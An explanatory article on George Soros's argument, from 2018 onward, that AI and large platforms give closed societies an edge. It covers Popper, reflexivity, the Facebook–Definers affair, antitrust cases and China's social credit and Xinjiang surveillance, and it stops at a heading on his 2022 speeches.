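# George Soros's warnings that AI threatens open societies

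## George Soros and the idea of an open society

George Soros is a Hungarian-born American financier who made his fortune running a hedge fund. He used much of it to build the Open Society Foundations, a network that funds work on human rights and democratic government around the world. Since 2018 he has warned that digital technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, favours repressive states over free ones. He argues that although AI could in theory serve either side equally well, in practice it gives rulers better tools for watching and steering people, which endanger any society that depends on people judging for themselves.

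He made the case in five speeches and an essay:

- January 2018, World Economic Forum, Davos: on the platforms, meaning large internet companies such as Facebook and Google
- January 2019, Davos: on China's use of AI to control its people
- January 2020, Davos: on Facebook and American politics, among other subjects
- January 2022, Hoover Institution, Stanford: on Xi Jinping's China
- May 2022, Davos: on the war in Ukraine, with a passage on AI
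- June 2023, an essay for the opinion site Project Syndicate: on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video

People sometimes mistakenly include the speech Soros gave in February 2023, on the eve of the Munich Security Conference, among his warnings about AI. He spoke about climate change, Ukraine and the politics of several large countries, but did not mention AI.

The warning rests on a political philosophy that Soros began to work out as a student, under the influence of the philosopher Karl Popper.

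### From Budapest to the China Fund

Soros comes from a Jewish family in Budapest and was 13 when Germany occupied Hungary in March 1944. More than 500,000 Hungarian Jews were then murdered, according to the Open Society Foundations' short biography, *George Soros*. His father, who had lived through the Russian Revolution, saw at once that the normal rules no longer applied and arranged false papers and hiding places for the family and for other Jews. Most of them survived. In *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, Soros (2019) called that year the formative experience of his life because it taught him early how much depends on the kind of regime in power. The Soviets then occupied Hungary, and he left for London in 1947.

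Soros finished his exams at the London School of Economics a year early and chose Popper as his tutor for the remaining year. He has dated this to the late 1950s, but it must have been earlier, because he moved to the United States in 1956. He went into finance and launched his own hedge fund in 1970. In *Open Society*, one of five lectures he gave in Budapest in October 2009, Soros (2010) recalled that as he approached fifty, the fund held $100 million, about $40 million of it his own, and he decided that this was enough.

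In 1979 Soros set up the Open Society Fund to help open up closed societies, make open ones work better and promote critical thinking. He began by giving scholarships to Black South Africans under apartheid. In 1984 he started a foundation in Communist Hungary as a joint venture with the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The Academy was under Communist control, but its representatives secretly sympathised with him. The venture went so well that he tried to repeat it across the Communist world.

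Soros's China Fund failed. It opened in October 1986 as a joint venture with a reformist think tank under Chen Yizi. Premier Zhao Ziyang backed it, his policy secretary Bao Tong championed it, and on paper it had complete autonomy. Opponents of reform then attacked Bao by claiming that Soros was a CIA agent, and they asked the internal security agency to investigate. To protect himself, Zhao replaced Chen with a senior official of the external security police, which had equal rank, so the internal agency could not interfere in its affairs. Soros approved the change. He was annoyed with Chen for giving too many grants to members of his own institute, and he did not know about the political fight. Applicants noticed who was now in charge and stayed away, but nobody told Soros why until a Chinese grantee risked explaining it to him in New York. When Zhao fell from power in 1989, Soros used the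 occasion to close the fund, just before the Tiananmen Square massacre.

In his 2019 speech, Soros blames himself for running a foundation in ways that were alien to people in China. By his own account, he had watched a one-party state take over a nominally independent institution thirty years before he spoke about databases and algorithms.

By 2017 he had given his foundations more than $32 billion. In June 2023, the same month as the essay on generative AI, he handed control of them to his son Alex, who had become chair in December 2022 (Cantrell, 2023, *George Soros hands his $25 billion empire to his 37-year-old millennial son*).

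### What Popper meant

As Soros (1997) noted in *The Capitalist Threat*, the French philosopher Henri Bergson coined the term "open society" in 1932. Popper made it widely known with *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper, an Austrian, worked on the book in New Zealand before and during the Second World War and called it part of his war effort. He wanted to explain where totalitarianism comes from, and he began with the limits of knowledge.

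Nobody can be certain that a theory is true. In science, one failed test refutes a law, but no number of successful tests proves it. Theories about how people ought to live together are no more certain. No one can therefore possess the final truth, and followers of an ideology who claim to possess it can impose it on everybody else only by force. People who accept that they may be wrong will want institutions that allow criticism and let them correct mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Popper's view that people in such a society regard the state as a human design, open to rational scrutiny, which exists to serve individuals and never the reverse.

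Popper's closed society has a rigid class order, tribal custom and unquestioned authority. He took Sparta as his model and Plato as its philosophical champion. Classicists objected, and found errors in his scholarship. Popper thought people submit to such a society partly out of fear, but also because freedom and personal responsibility leave many of them isolated and anxious, and a closed society offers regularity and a shared life.

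Popper's theory of democracy follows from the same modesty about knowledge. Thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) said that he had replaced this with the practical question of how people can set up a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Majority voting was the best answer he knew. He thought that voters who have lived under a government and felt its effects are somewhat qualified to judge it, though he did not claim that majorities are usually right. On this view, an election is a way of correcting errors, and how well it works depends on how well voters understand what their rulers have done.

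### Soros's definitions

Popper saw nothing to gain from defining words such as "freedom", and he gave no exact definition of an open society. Soros has given several definitions, and in the 2019 speech he used the term for a society where the rule of law prevails, as opposed to rule by one person, and where the state protects human rights and individual freedom. He added that, in his personal view, an open society should take special care of people who suffer discrimination or exclusion and those who cannot defend themselves.

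At Davos three years later, Soros (2022) put this more simply, saying that the state protects the freedom of the individual in an open society, while the individual serves the rulers of the state in a closed one. In Munich in 2023, he said instead that the individual in a closed society serves the interests of the state.

The short version is easy to apply and, unlike the 2019 one, defines both kinds of society, but it drops the rule of law and the care for the excluded. The change from "rulers" to "state" also matters, because someone who works for the rulers' benefit is plainly exploited, whereas someone who serves the state may believe in it. Soros admitted in Munich that closed societies also consider themselves the better system, and that his contrast leaves out the many countries that avoid aligning with either side. He had already called a simple division into open and closed inadequate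 in *The Age of Fallibility* (2006), because anarchy and failed states threaten an open society as much as dictators do.

Both short definitions also leave out private companies that shape what voters see and believe, because they concern only the individual and the state. Soros bases his view of such companies as a threat on his theory of how thinking and events affect each other.

### Fallibility and reflexivity

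Soros sets out the theory most fully in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, a paper for a 2013 issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. The theory has two premises. The first, fallibility, is that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly. They can know particular facts, but the world is too complex to understand as a whole, so they simplify, and their overall picture is biased, inconsistent, or both. The second, reflexivity, is that people act on these imperfect views and so change the situation, which then changes their views.

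He gets from the first premise to the second by separating two jobs that thinking does. In what he calls the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, and the world shapes their views. In the manipulative function they try to change the world to their advantage, and their views shape the world. Written as functions:

views = f(situation)

situation = g(views)

Neither line would be a problem on its own. When both operate, each line's input is the other's output, so neither has an independent starting point. People therefore cannot get all the knowledge they need for their decisions, and their actions seldom turn out quite as they intended.

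This also affects what it means for a statement to be true. In *The Human Uncertainty Principle*, another of the Budapest lectures, Soros (2010) compared "It is raining" with "This is a revolutionary moment". The first is true or false whatever anyone says, but the truth of the second depends partly on how many people believe it and act on it, so the facts no longer provide an independent check.

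His simplest example of the loop is a property boom. Suppose a bank lends up to 80 per cent of a house's value. A house worth 100 supports a loan of 80. Credit is cheap, so more buyers can borrow, and their bids push the price to 120. The old loan of 80 now comes to only two thirds of the value of the house. It looks safer than on the day the bank made it. Fewer borrowers default, since anyone in trouble can sell at a profit, and the bank takes this as a reason to relax its standards. It will now lend 96 on the same house, which brings in more buyers. The bankers' mistake is to think that the value of the collateral has nothing to do with their own willingness to lend. Once lending slows, prices stop rising. If the house falls back to 100, a loan of 96 has almost no cushion, lenders force sales, and the sales push prices down further. (The numbers are only an illustration; the mechanism is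 Soros's.)

Defaults did fall, which seemed to confirm the bankers' belief, but the belief itself had caused the fall. For a while, studying the data would not have corrected them. Soros calls this positive feedback, in which views and reality reinforce each other and drift apart until the gap becomes too wide to ignore. In negative feedback, the results of people's mistakes bring their views closer to the facts.

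Economists have mostly been unimpressed. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, wrote that Soros's account of boom and bust "is not a theory at all" and that Soros neglected existing work on disequilibrium. Soros lists predecessors, among them John Maynard Keynes and the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. When critics tell him that he is stating the obvious, he partly agrees but replies that economics has ignored it. His political argument needs only the more modest claim, which is hard to deny, that beliefs can change the facts people would use to test them.

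### The amendment to Popper

Soros had accepted Popper's case for open society for half a century before he found what he considered a flaw in it. He was prompted by the re-election of George W. Bush in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq on what Soros regarded as false pretences. In *Open Society* he traced the flaw to Popper's hidden assumption that people debate to understand reality. Politicians, he argued, debate to win elections and stay in power, and if deception works better than honesty, a politician who feels bound by the facts is at a disadvantage. Soros asked himself how he could have missed this when he had given manipulation such a large place in his own theory of markets.

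Soros concluded that people must care more about understanding reality than about manipulating it for free debate to produce more far-sighted policy than a regime that suppresses dissent. He therefore made the pursuit of truth an explicit requirement of an open society and asked voters to value truthfulness and punish deception.

In the same lecture he explained why they often do neither. Late in the nineteenth century businesses discovered that branding and advertising raised their profits. They later studied consumers' motives and tested messages on focus groups, and political campaigns eventually adopted these methods. Economic theory had taken people's wants as given, and democratic theory had done much the same with voters' opinions, but skilled persuaders could now shape both. If an open society can correct its mistakes only while its citizens want the truth and can find it, then whoever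 controls their attention and information can keep it from correcting them, even if elections continue.

Soros gave manipulators a reason to stop. He argued that talk cannot change some parts of reality, so their plans will go wrong unless they understand those parts. The Bush administration, for example, rallied the country behind the Iraq war and lost American power and influence as a result. This argument is weaker than he needs, because the eventual failure of deceivers does little to help the people they have deceived in the meantime, and a ruler who wants only to stay in office may never suffer for the deception.

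Students of Popper have questioned whether Soros read him correctly. In *Soros and Popper*, Notturno (2013) agreed that fallibility and reflexivity matter but thought that Soros had misunderstood Popper and was closer to him than he realised. Soros had argued that social science needs its own methods and standards because only human affairs are reflexive. Notturno doubted both claims. In the same journal, Beinhocker's *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science* (2013) argued that natural and artificial systems can be reflexive too. Soros conceded to Beinhocker, in a postscript to his own paper, that strictly separating the sciences could do more harm than good in the long run. He had already wondered in the paper itself whether a computerised trading program might count as a "thinking participant". He left the question open, while noting that humans have language, emotions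 and culture.

A more damaging objection, made in a review of *The Age of Fallibility* in The New York Review of Books in October 2006, is that Popper and Soros both treat failed policies as mistaken hypotheses that criticism can correct, when some political beliefs are not hypotheses. The reviewer's example was the idea, common on the American Christian right, that the United States can rid the world of evil. Such a belief gives meaning to those who hold it, and failure does not refute it for them. The reviewer added that Russia and China, though closed or half-closed, had been correcting their foreign-policy errors better than the United States, the leading open society.

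Soros did not answer the review in his 2009 lectures, but he moved some way towards its view. He said that Americans no longer minded being deceived, and that his new requirement would be hard to meet. The requirement does not remove the difficulty, since a voter who is sure of a revealed truth already believes that she cares about truth. Soros therefore fell back on a second argument, that individual freedom is worth having for its own sake, even where an open society works badly or does not exist. This argument does not depend on how well voters reason, but he conceded that it is not self-evident either, and named China as a country where people do not generally accept it.

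## The case against Facebook and Google, 2018 to 2020

In his 2009 lectures, Soros blamed politicians and advertisers for the decay of public debate. At Davos on 25 January 2018, after warning about North Korea, climate change and Donald Trump, he spent much of his speech criticizing Facebook and Google. He argued that they had often played an innovative and liberating role but had grown into monopolies that obstructed innovation.

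### From network effects to elections

Soros attributed the phenomenal growth of Facebook and Google to rising marginal returns. A messaging service is worth little to its first user but becomes more valuable to everyone with each person who joins, so the largest network attracts new users more easily than its rivals do. He said the two companies effectively controlled over half of all internet advertising revenue. Publishers had to use the platforms and accept whatever terms they offered, while the platforms avoided paying for the content or taking responsibility for it.

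Users pay nothing, so the true customers are the advertisers, who buy the users' attention. Soros compared the way social media companies exploit the social environment to the way mining companies exploit the physical one. A platform has more attention to sell the longer people stay, and he accused the companies of deliberately engineering addiction for this reason. He thought adolescents were especially at risk, and he likened the companies to casinos, which have learned to hook gamblers until they bet money they do not have.

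Soros argued that when a few companies direct people's attention, people give up their autonomy, or what the philosopher John Stuart Mill called "the freedom of mind". Open debate depends on this freedom, and those who grow up without it may struggle to get it back. People who lack it are easy to manipulate, and Soros said such manipulation had already played an important role in the 2016 US presidential election.

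Soros's economic argument is stronger than his psychological one. He gave no evidence in the speech that the companies set out to addict people, or that manipulation on their sites had changed votes in 2016. Someone can waste hours on Facebook every day and still vote as she would have anyway. To link attention to elections, he needed to show that control over what people look at changes what they believe, and by how much.

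Soros also warned that authoritarian states already had surveillance systems and that the platforms were building their own. He said "there could be an alliance" between the two, which might produce totalitarian control beyond anything Aldous Huxley or George Orwell had imagined. He expected such alliances first in Russia and China. Chinese companies, he said, were protected by their government as national champions, and American companies might compromise themselves to enter these markets. When he quoted the passage at Davos a year later, he said instead that "an alliance is emerging".

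So far, American companies have not acted as Soros warned. Google worked on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, but abandoned it after journalists revealed the project in August 2018 and employees protested. Russia blocked Facebook in March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine.

Soros mentioned AI only once in his 2018 speech, when he said that the giants were poised to dominate new growth areas such as driverless cars. His worry there was market power, and he did not yet connect AI with surveillance.

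### Public utilities and European law

Soros argued that Facebook and Google, as near-monopoly distributors of information, were public utilities, and that governments should regulate them more strictly to preserve competition and give everyone fair access. He did not expect the United States to do this because he thought its regulators were too weak to withstand the companies' political influence. The European Union had no platform giants of its own, and he preferred its law, which forbids the abuse of monopoly power however a company acquired it. American enforcers, he said, looked mainly at monopolies built through acquisitions and measured harm by whether customers paid more. That is almost impossible to prove when a service is free, and it ignores the value of the data that users hand over.

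Soros predicted that regulation and taxation would be the platforms' undoing, though he did not propose a tax himself. He said their days were "numbered" and that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, would be their nemesis.

The EU has since gone beyond the law Soros praised. Under the older rules, officials have to prove abuse case by case, and by his count they needed seven years to build the case against Google. The Digital Markets Act, whose main obligations took effect in March 2024, sets out in advance what the largest platforms may not do, such as ranking their own services above competitors'. In April 2025 the European Commission used it to fine Meta, Facebook's parent company, €200 million. Meta's 2024 revenue was more than $160 billion.

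American courts proved less helpless than Soros thought. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and in April 2025 another reached a similar finding about the tools that websites and advertisers use to trade advertising space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that Google had unlawfully tied its ad exchange to the software publishers use to sell space, and that its policies led to publishers paying too much. Free services were no obstacle in that case, because publishers and advertisers pay in money. The government also challenged Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, the kind of deal Soros thought American enforcers were readiest to pursue, but it lost. In November 2025 the judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly now that TikTok and YouTube competed for the same users'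 time.

Neither Google case ended in a breakup. In the advertising case, the Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell the exchange and the publishers' software. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused in September 2026, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She instead ordered Google to change its conduct, including by integrating its products closely with its rivals'. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that two judges had found that Google broke the law and let it keep its competitive weapons. He works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that has received money from Soros.

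Soros gave no date for the end of the platforms' dominance, so his prediction is hard to disprove. But Vestager left office in 2024, and neither company has been broken up.

Soros put a number on one forecast, that "at this rate" Facebook would run out of people to convert in less than three years. He noted that it had taken eight and a half years to reach a billion users and half as long to reach the second billion. He did not explain the calculation, but if each billion took half as long as the one before, the third would take about 2.1 years and the fourth about 1.1. Facebook passed two billion users in mid-2017, so it would have had four billion by the autumn of 2020. That is roughly everyone online outside China, where the government blocks Facebook. It actually had about 2.8 billion users at the end of 2020, and the third billion took six years.

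Facebook's user growth slowed long before it ran out of people to sign up, and the slowdown has hurt the company less than Soros implied. Prior (2026), in *Soros Fund Management's 596% Bet On Meta Platforms*, put Meta's latest annual revenue growth at 26 per cent and noted that AI can make each advertisement more relevant and therefore more profitable without adding users. This fits Soros's account of attention as the product much better than his forecast.

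### Facebook investigates Soros

Facebook had no comment on the speech, BNN reported at the time. Within days, Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, emailed senior communications and policy executives to ask why Soros had attacked the company and whether he stood to gain by having shorted its stock, or bet that the price would fall. The suspicion was not absurd, since Soros is famous for having bet against the British pound in 1992. The New York Times reported the email, citing three people who knew about it, in a story that WRAL republished as *Sheryl Sandberg Is Said to Have Asked Facebook Staff to Research*. Facebook said its research on Soros had already begun when she asked.

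Facebook gave the job to Definers Public Affairs, a Washington firm with Republican ties that it had hired in 2017. In *Elliot Schrage on Definers*, a note to employees, Facebook's outgoing head of communications and policy explained that the firm had searched public information for a financial motive behind Soros's criticism, but he did not report that it had found one (Schrage, 2018).

Facebook then asked Definers to find out who was behind Freedom from Facebook, a coalition that had begun to campaign against the company. In a two-page document given to reporters, Definers pointed out that at least four of the coalition's member groups received money from Soros or had ties to him. Ioanes's *Here's how Facebook tried to tie George Soros to an anti-Facebook group* quotes Definers as writing that it was "very possible" that he was funding the campaign itself. At the same time, according to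 VICE News' *Facebook is so afraid of this man it smeared him*, the firm spread the charge that the coalition was antisemitic. Protesters in Congress had held up signs showing Sandberg and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as a two-headed octopus with its tentacles around the earth.

The New York Times made all this public on 14 November 2018 in *Delay, deny and deflect* (Frankel, Confessore and colleagues, 2018), an investigation of how Facebook's leaders had dealt with a run of scandals. Definers had told reporters that Soros was secretly driving what looked like widespread opposition to Facebook, according to a passage of the article quoted by Common Dreams (2018). Facebook dropped the firm at once. Fleishman (2018) reported in *Facebook Fires PR Firm That Tried Linking the Social Network's Opponents* that Zuckerberg told reporters he had not known about the firm's tactics until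 he read the story. The company still defended the purpose of the work, which was to show that the campaign was not spontaneous but had the support of "a well-known critic of our company".

Patrick Gaspard, then president of the Open Society Foundations, immediately wrote to Sandberg. His letter, printed in Axios' *George Soros' foundations blast Facebook as threat to democracy* (2018), reminded her that a worldwide effort to demonise Soros had contributed to death threats and the delivery of a pipe bomb to his home, and that much of the antisemitic material about him spread through Facebook. Gaspard wrote that the company had now joined this effort. Rashad Robinson, head of the racial-justice group Color of Change, thought the Definers story echoed the old tale that Jews control the world and insulted a Black organisation that had its own ideas.

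Tim Miller of Definers replied that the document was "entirely factual" and that he had defended Soros against smears before. BuzzFeed News' *This Document Is Some Of The Research Facebook Commissioned On George Soros* (2018) published it and found it "largely innocuous". The individual facts seem to have been sound. But Definers invited reporters to conclude from them that Soros was secretly behind the campaign, which was a problem because the facts did not establish it and antisemites were already telling similar stories.

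Sandberg at first denied knowing that Facebook had hired Definers. A week after the investigation appeared, she acknowledged receiving a few emails that mentioned the firm. She took responsibility for its work and said that nobody had meant to play into an antisemitic narrative, an idea that she, as a Jew, found abhorrent. Her January email asking about Soros's trading came out at the end of November. On 4 December, Gaspard wrote to Facebook's board that Sandberg "did not speak in good faith". The board replied the next day that her question had been "entirely appropriate given her role as COO" (Stampler, 2018, *Facebook's Board Wrote Soros' Foundation A Letter Fully Supporting Sheryl Sandberg*).

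The board was right on that narrow point, because any company would want to know whether an investor who calls it a menace also profits when its shares fall. But Gaspard's main complaint was about what Definers had told reporters, and the board answered it only by repeating that Sandberg had not known. The foundations had asked for an independent investigation and a full public report, according to Gizmodo. Facebook assigned the review of its consultants to Nick Clegg, one of its own executives.

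### Grants and shareholdings

Soros's foundations funded some of Facebook's critics. The Open Markets Institute and Color of Change confirmed receiving money from him. Color of Change called him one of many funders. Another was a foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Definers also listed the campaign groups MoveOn and SumOfUs as recipients. The foundations acknowledged supporting a few of the groups but said they had made no grants for campaigns against Facebook.

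The coalition's original funder was David Magerman, a philanthropist and former hedge fund executive from Pennsylvania. Its spokesman said no Soros money had reached the campaign, directly or indirectly. Indirect funding is hard to rule out, because a general grant to a member group helps pay the staff who do its campaigning. But funding some members of a coalition is far from running it.

As for his own finances, Soros had closed his hedge fund to outsiders and turned it into a family office. Burton (2020) wrote in *George Soros to start $1 billion university to fight authoritarianism* that Soros Fund Management now mostly managed money for the foundations. The firm held Meta shares worth $109.9 million on 30 September 2026, according to its latest filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, after increasing the position by 596 per cent in three months. The shares made up 1.29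 per cent of its disclosed holdings, and Meta's share price has since fallen by about 15 per cent. Prior describes George Soros as running the firm, but Dawn Fitzpatrick has been responsible for investment decisions since it hired her as chief investment officer in 2017. Alex Soros was the only family member on the investment committee when his father handed over to him in 2023.

The holding means that the foundations benefit if Meta does well, which is the opposite of the motive Sandberg suspected. It does not settle her question about 2018. A filing from that year would not settle it either, because investors do not have to list short sales in these reports.

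### Facebook and Trump

Soros made a more specific complaint at a dinner in Davos on 23 January 2020. He said he saw an "informal mutual assistance operation or agreement developing between Trump and Facebook", in which Facebook would work to re-elect the president and he would protect the company. Bloomberg noted that Soros offered no evidence, as The Washington Times (2020) pointed out the next day. A Facebook spokesman called the claim "just plain wrong", according to Daily Maverick.

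Eight days later Soros set out his evidence in The New York Times. *Mark Zuckerberg Should Not Be in Control of Facebook* (Soros, 2020) began with the 2016 election, when Facebook staff worked inside Trump's campaign to improve its advertising. The campaign's digital director credited Facebook with giving Trump the edge. In September 2019 Zuckerberg met Trump in the Oval Office, and nobody outside the meeting knew what they said. Facebook had since decided not to fact-check candidates' advertisements, and Trump seemed content with that. Soros also blamed American law, which shields platforms from liability for what users post, and wanted Facebook to answer for its content as a publisher does.

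This is evidence of a shared interest more than an agreement. Soros wrote that Facebook had offered Hillary Clinton's campaign the same help and that her campaign had turned it down. The rule on political advertisements also applied to Trump's opponents. In the same article, Soros narrowed his claim to say he believed that Trump and Zuckerberg realised their interests were aligned, Trump's in winning elections and Zuckerberg's in making money. Facebook denied that too, telling Fox Business that the idea of its siding with any one politician or party "runs counter to our values and the facts" (*Facebook says Soros allegations 'wrong' after Zuckerberg criticism*).

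In February Zuckerberg called for more regulation of the internet, and Soros answered in a letter to the Financial Times, quoted at length in *Mark Zuckerberg and Trump have struck deal to help president get re-elected* (Lovett, 2020). Soros wrote that Facebook did not have to wait for governments. It could refuse all political advertising until after the November election, and it should turn down any advertisement it had doubts about. He thought this unlikely, and repeated that Zuckerberg and Sandberg should lose control of the company. Facebook instead barred only new political advertisements in the last week of the campaign, and stopped all of them once the polls had closed.

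Trump lost that election. On 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the Capitol, Facebook suspended him, and it later set the term at two years. The suspension is some evidence against a pact of mutual assistance between them, but a president with two weeks left in office could no longer protect the company. A company that cared only about profit, as Soros thought Facebook did, might have done the same.

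Events after Trump's return to office come closer to Soros's description. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and Zuckerberg said he would work with Trump to resist foreign governments that went after American companies. The same month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations hit American firms. All of this was public, and it did not fully protect Meta, which his administration took to trial in April 2025 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

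## AI as a tool of state control in China, 2019 to 2022

In 2018 Soros had mentioned AI only in passing. When he returned to Davos on 24 January 2019, he made AI his main subject and China his main example.

### The argument of the 2019 speech

Soros moved between autobiography, Chinese politics and trade policy, but his reasoning about AI comes down to four steps:

1. Machine learning and AI produce instruments of control, technologies that let a state watch, rate and steer its people.
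2. Such instruments are useful to rulers who want control, but they threaten a society built on individual freedom.
3. Open societies therefore have to regulate the companies that make them, while authoritarian governments can declare the same companies national champions.
4. So AI gives closed societies a built-in advantage over open ones.

The conclusion, here called the asymmetry claim, conflates two advantages. A ruler who can identify protesters is more likely to stay in power, but his country will not necessarily outdo free countries in wealth, weapons or influence. Soros linked the two through the national champions, because he thought government backing had let some Chinese state-owned companies catch up with the multinational giants and even overtake them. He also left open whether the danger to open societies came from China's use of these tools or from their own. Export controls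 might help against China's use, but only domestic law can deal with use by open societies themselves.

His proposals dealt mostly with China. He wanted the United States to stop waging a trade war with practically the whole world and to concentrate on Beijing. He also wanted it to crack down on the Chinese telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, because he thought their dominance of 5G networks would be an unacceptable security risk. A year earlier he had wanted to draw China further into the institutions of global governance, but Xi's conduct had changed his mind.

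Soros distinguished Xi from the Chinese people. He put his hopes in the business community and in officials who might uphold a Confucian tradition in which advisers speak out against the emperor, even at the risk of exile or execution. He imagined that the United States and China might reach a settlement like the treaty that founded the United Nations once Xi and Trump had both left power.

Governments acted most firmly against Huawei. The United States restricted sales to it in May 2019, and Britain ordered the removal of its equipment from 5G networks in July 2020. These measures protected foreign networks but could do little about surveillance inside China, where the police buy from domestic firms.

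The day after the speech, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying called such remarks "meaningless and not worth refuting" (Euronews, *China says Soros criticism of Xi is meaningless*, 2019). She added that it was clear who was opening doors and building roads and who was building walls (AFP, *Beijing dismisses Soros' anti-China remarks as 'meaningless'*, 2019). Chandler noted in *At Davos, a Tale of Two Chinas* (Fortune, 2019) that the speech put Soros, a favourite villain of American conservatives, in "remarkable alignment with Trump on China". A sympathetic commentary in Asia Times (2019) pointed out that the European Parliament, Vice President Mike Pence and the democracy watchdog Freedom House had all criticised China's social credit system before Soros did. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Pence, at least, had described the system in much the same mistaken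 way.

### Social credit as Soros saw it and as it is

Soros predicted that China would gather all the information available about a person in one central database. Algorithms would then judge whether that person posed a threat to the one-party state, which would treat them accordingly. He acknowledged that the system was not yet fully operational but thought its direction was clear.

Specialists in Chinese law had already described something much less unified. In *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems—So Far*, Creemers (2018) wrote that social credit "is not, in fact, one system" but a collection of central and local schemes run by both state and private bodies. After Pence called it Orwellian in October 2018, Horsley replied in *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real* that the system, as generally portrayed, did not exist. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) found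 in *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* that the plan had never included a single score for individual behaviour. Some pilot projects used points, but officials had mainly worked on digital records of whether people and companies obey the law, and government departments had trouble sharing even those.

The files can still hurt people. For example, courts blacklist those who fail to comply with judgments and bar them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. But these penalties are based on a recorded breach of a legal duty rather than an algorithm's estimate of someone's loyalty.

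The system has since become more administrative. On 31 March 2025 the Communist Party and the government issued a guideline with 23 measures to help build a unified national market. According to China's State Council, the planning agency behind the policy admitted that rules were inconsistent and that officials shared too little information. More than six years after Soros spoke of a central database, the government was still trying to get its departments to share their records.

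The guideline is nonetheless ambitious, calling for a system that covers every type of entity and all aspects of social and economic development. Backer (2025), a law professor at Pennsylvania State University, considered it perhaps the project's first major theoretical development since 2014 and thought it might surprise those who had come to see social credit as narrow and technical. Later developments mostly concerned business. Rules in force since 1 April 2026 set out how companies can have negative records removed, according to *Corporate Reputation in China*, by the law firm CMS. The same month, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) described plans for common standards that should make it easier for small firms to borrow. A national social credit law was still unfinished in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development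 Law*.

Policing in China supports Soros's argument better than the social credit system does. In Xinjiang, the police have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data on residents and flag people for investigation. This resembles the database and the algorithms for judging people that Soros described in his speech, although the police aimed it mainly at Uyghurs and other Muslims in one region. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, called the citizen score "more bogeyman than reality" and thought people should worry about more invasive kinds of surveillance, in China and elsewhere. A contributor to a debate on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, likewise warned against treating social credit as if it were everything the Chinese state does with data.

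Facial recognition is a better example for Soros than a nationwide loyalty score, which would have been unique to a closed society, but it separates closed societies from open ones less clearly because police forces in open societies buy it too.

### Xi, BlackRock and the national champions

Soros returned to the subject in three newspaper articles in the late summer of 2021. In *Xi's Dictatorship Threatens the Chinese State* (The Wall Street Journal, 14 August), Soros (2021) called Xi "the most dangerous enemy of open societies in the world". He was disturbed that "so many" Chinese found social credit attractive, whereas in 2019 he had said that "some Chinese" did. He still described it as a surveillance system that taught people not to criticise Xi.

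Soros wrote mostly about business and argued that Xi was subduing anyone rich enough to exercise independent power. The authorities had stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, disciplined the ride-hailing company Didi after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring companies. Large private firms now had a party representative who outranked the company president, which gave managers a reason to wait for instructions instead of innovating.

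Two weeks later, Soros (2021) wrote in the Financial Times article *Investors in Xi's China Face a Rude Awakening* that Xi regarded all Chinese companies as instruments of the one-party state. His example was ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which the government had taken a stake and a board seat. He thought this gave Beijing first-hand access to one of the world's largest stores of personal data. The stake was in fact 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary, though the board seat may have mattered more.

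These articles are hard to reconcile with the 2019 speech, which treated the power to promote national champions as part of closed societies' advantage. By 2021 Soros thought the same power was ruining the companies, and he accused Xi of threatening "the geese that lay the golden eggs". If he was right, closed societies also restrain their technology companies, though to secure obedience rather than to protect freedom, and they invent less as a result.

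In the third article, *BlackRock's China Blunder*, Soros (2021) attacked BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which had just become the first foreign-owned company to offer mutual funds to Chinese consumers. He called pouring billions of dollars into China "a tragic mistake" that would probably lose clients' money and would help prop up Xi's regime. He asked Congress to let the Securities and Exchange Commission limit the flow of funds to China.

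BlackRock answered that trade between the United States and China had exceeded $600 billion in 2020, and that BlackRock could help China with its growing retirement crisis, according to Fox Business' *BlackRock responds to Soros' criticism of its China investments*. Its first fund in China raised 6.7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, and closed ahead of schedule, Bloomberg reported in *BlackRock’s first China fund raises $1 billion as Soros calls their strategy* (2021). Mainland Chinese shares had fallen by about a third by early 2024, so Soros's financial warning held up for a while. His political warning fits the fund poorly, because the fund took savings from people in China and did not bring American money to Xi. The warning applied better to BlackRock's advice that investors triple their allocation to Chinese assets.

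Chinese state media were harsher than the foreign ministry had been. Global Times called Soros a "global economic terrorist" and "the son of Satan", according to finews.asia's *George Soros Launches Media Offensive Against China's President*. The newspaper also accused him of financing Jimmy Lai, the jailed Hong Kong newspaper owner, but Asia Times noted that it cited no evidence. From the left, the economist Michael Hudson argued in CounterPunch's *Soros' Dream* (2021) that what Soros called a crackdown on private enterprise was a curb on rent-seeking and unearned income. Hudson's argument is plausible for tutoring companies and property developers, but it doesn't address who can see the data.

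### The speeches of 2022

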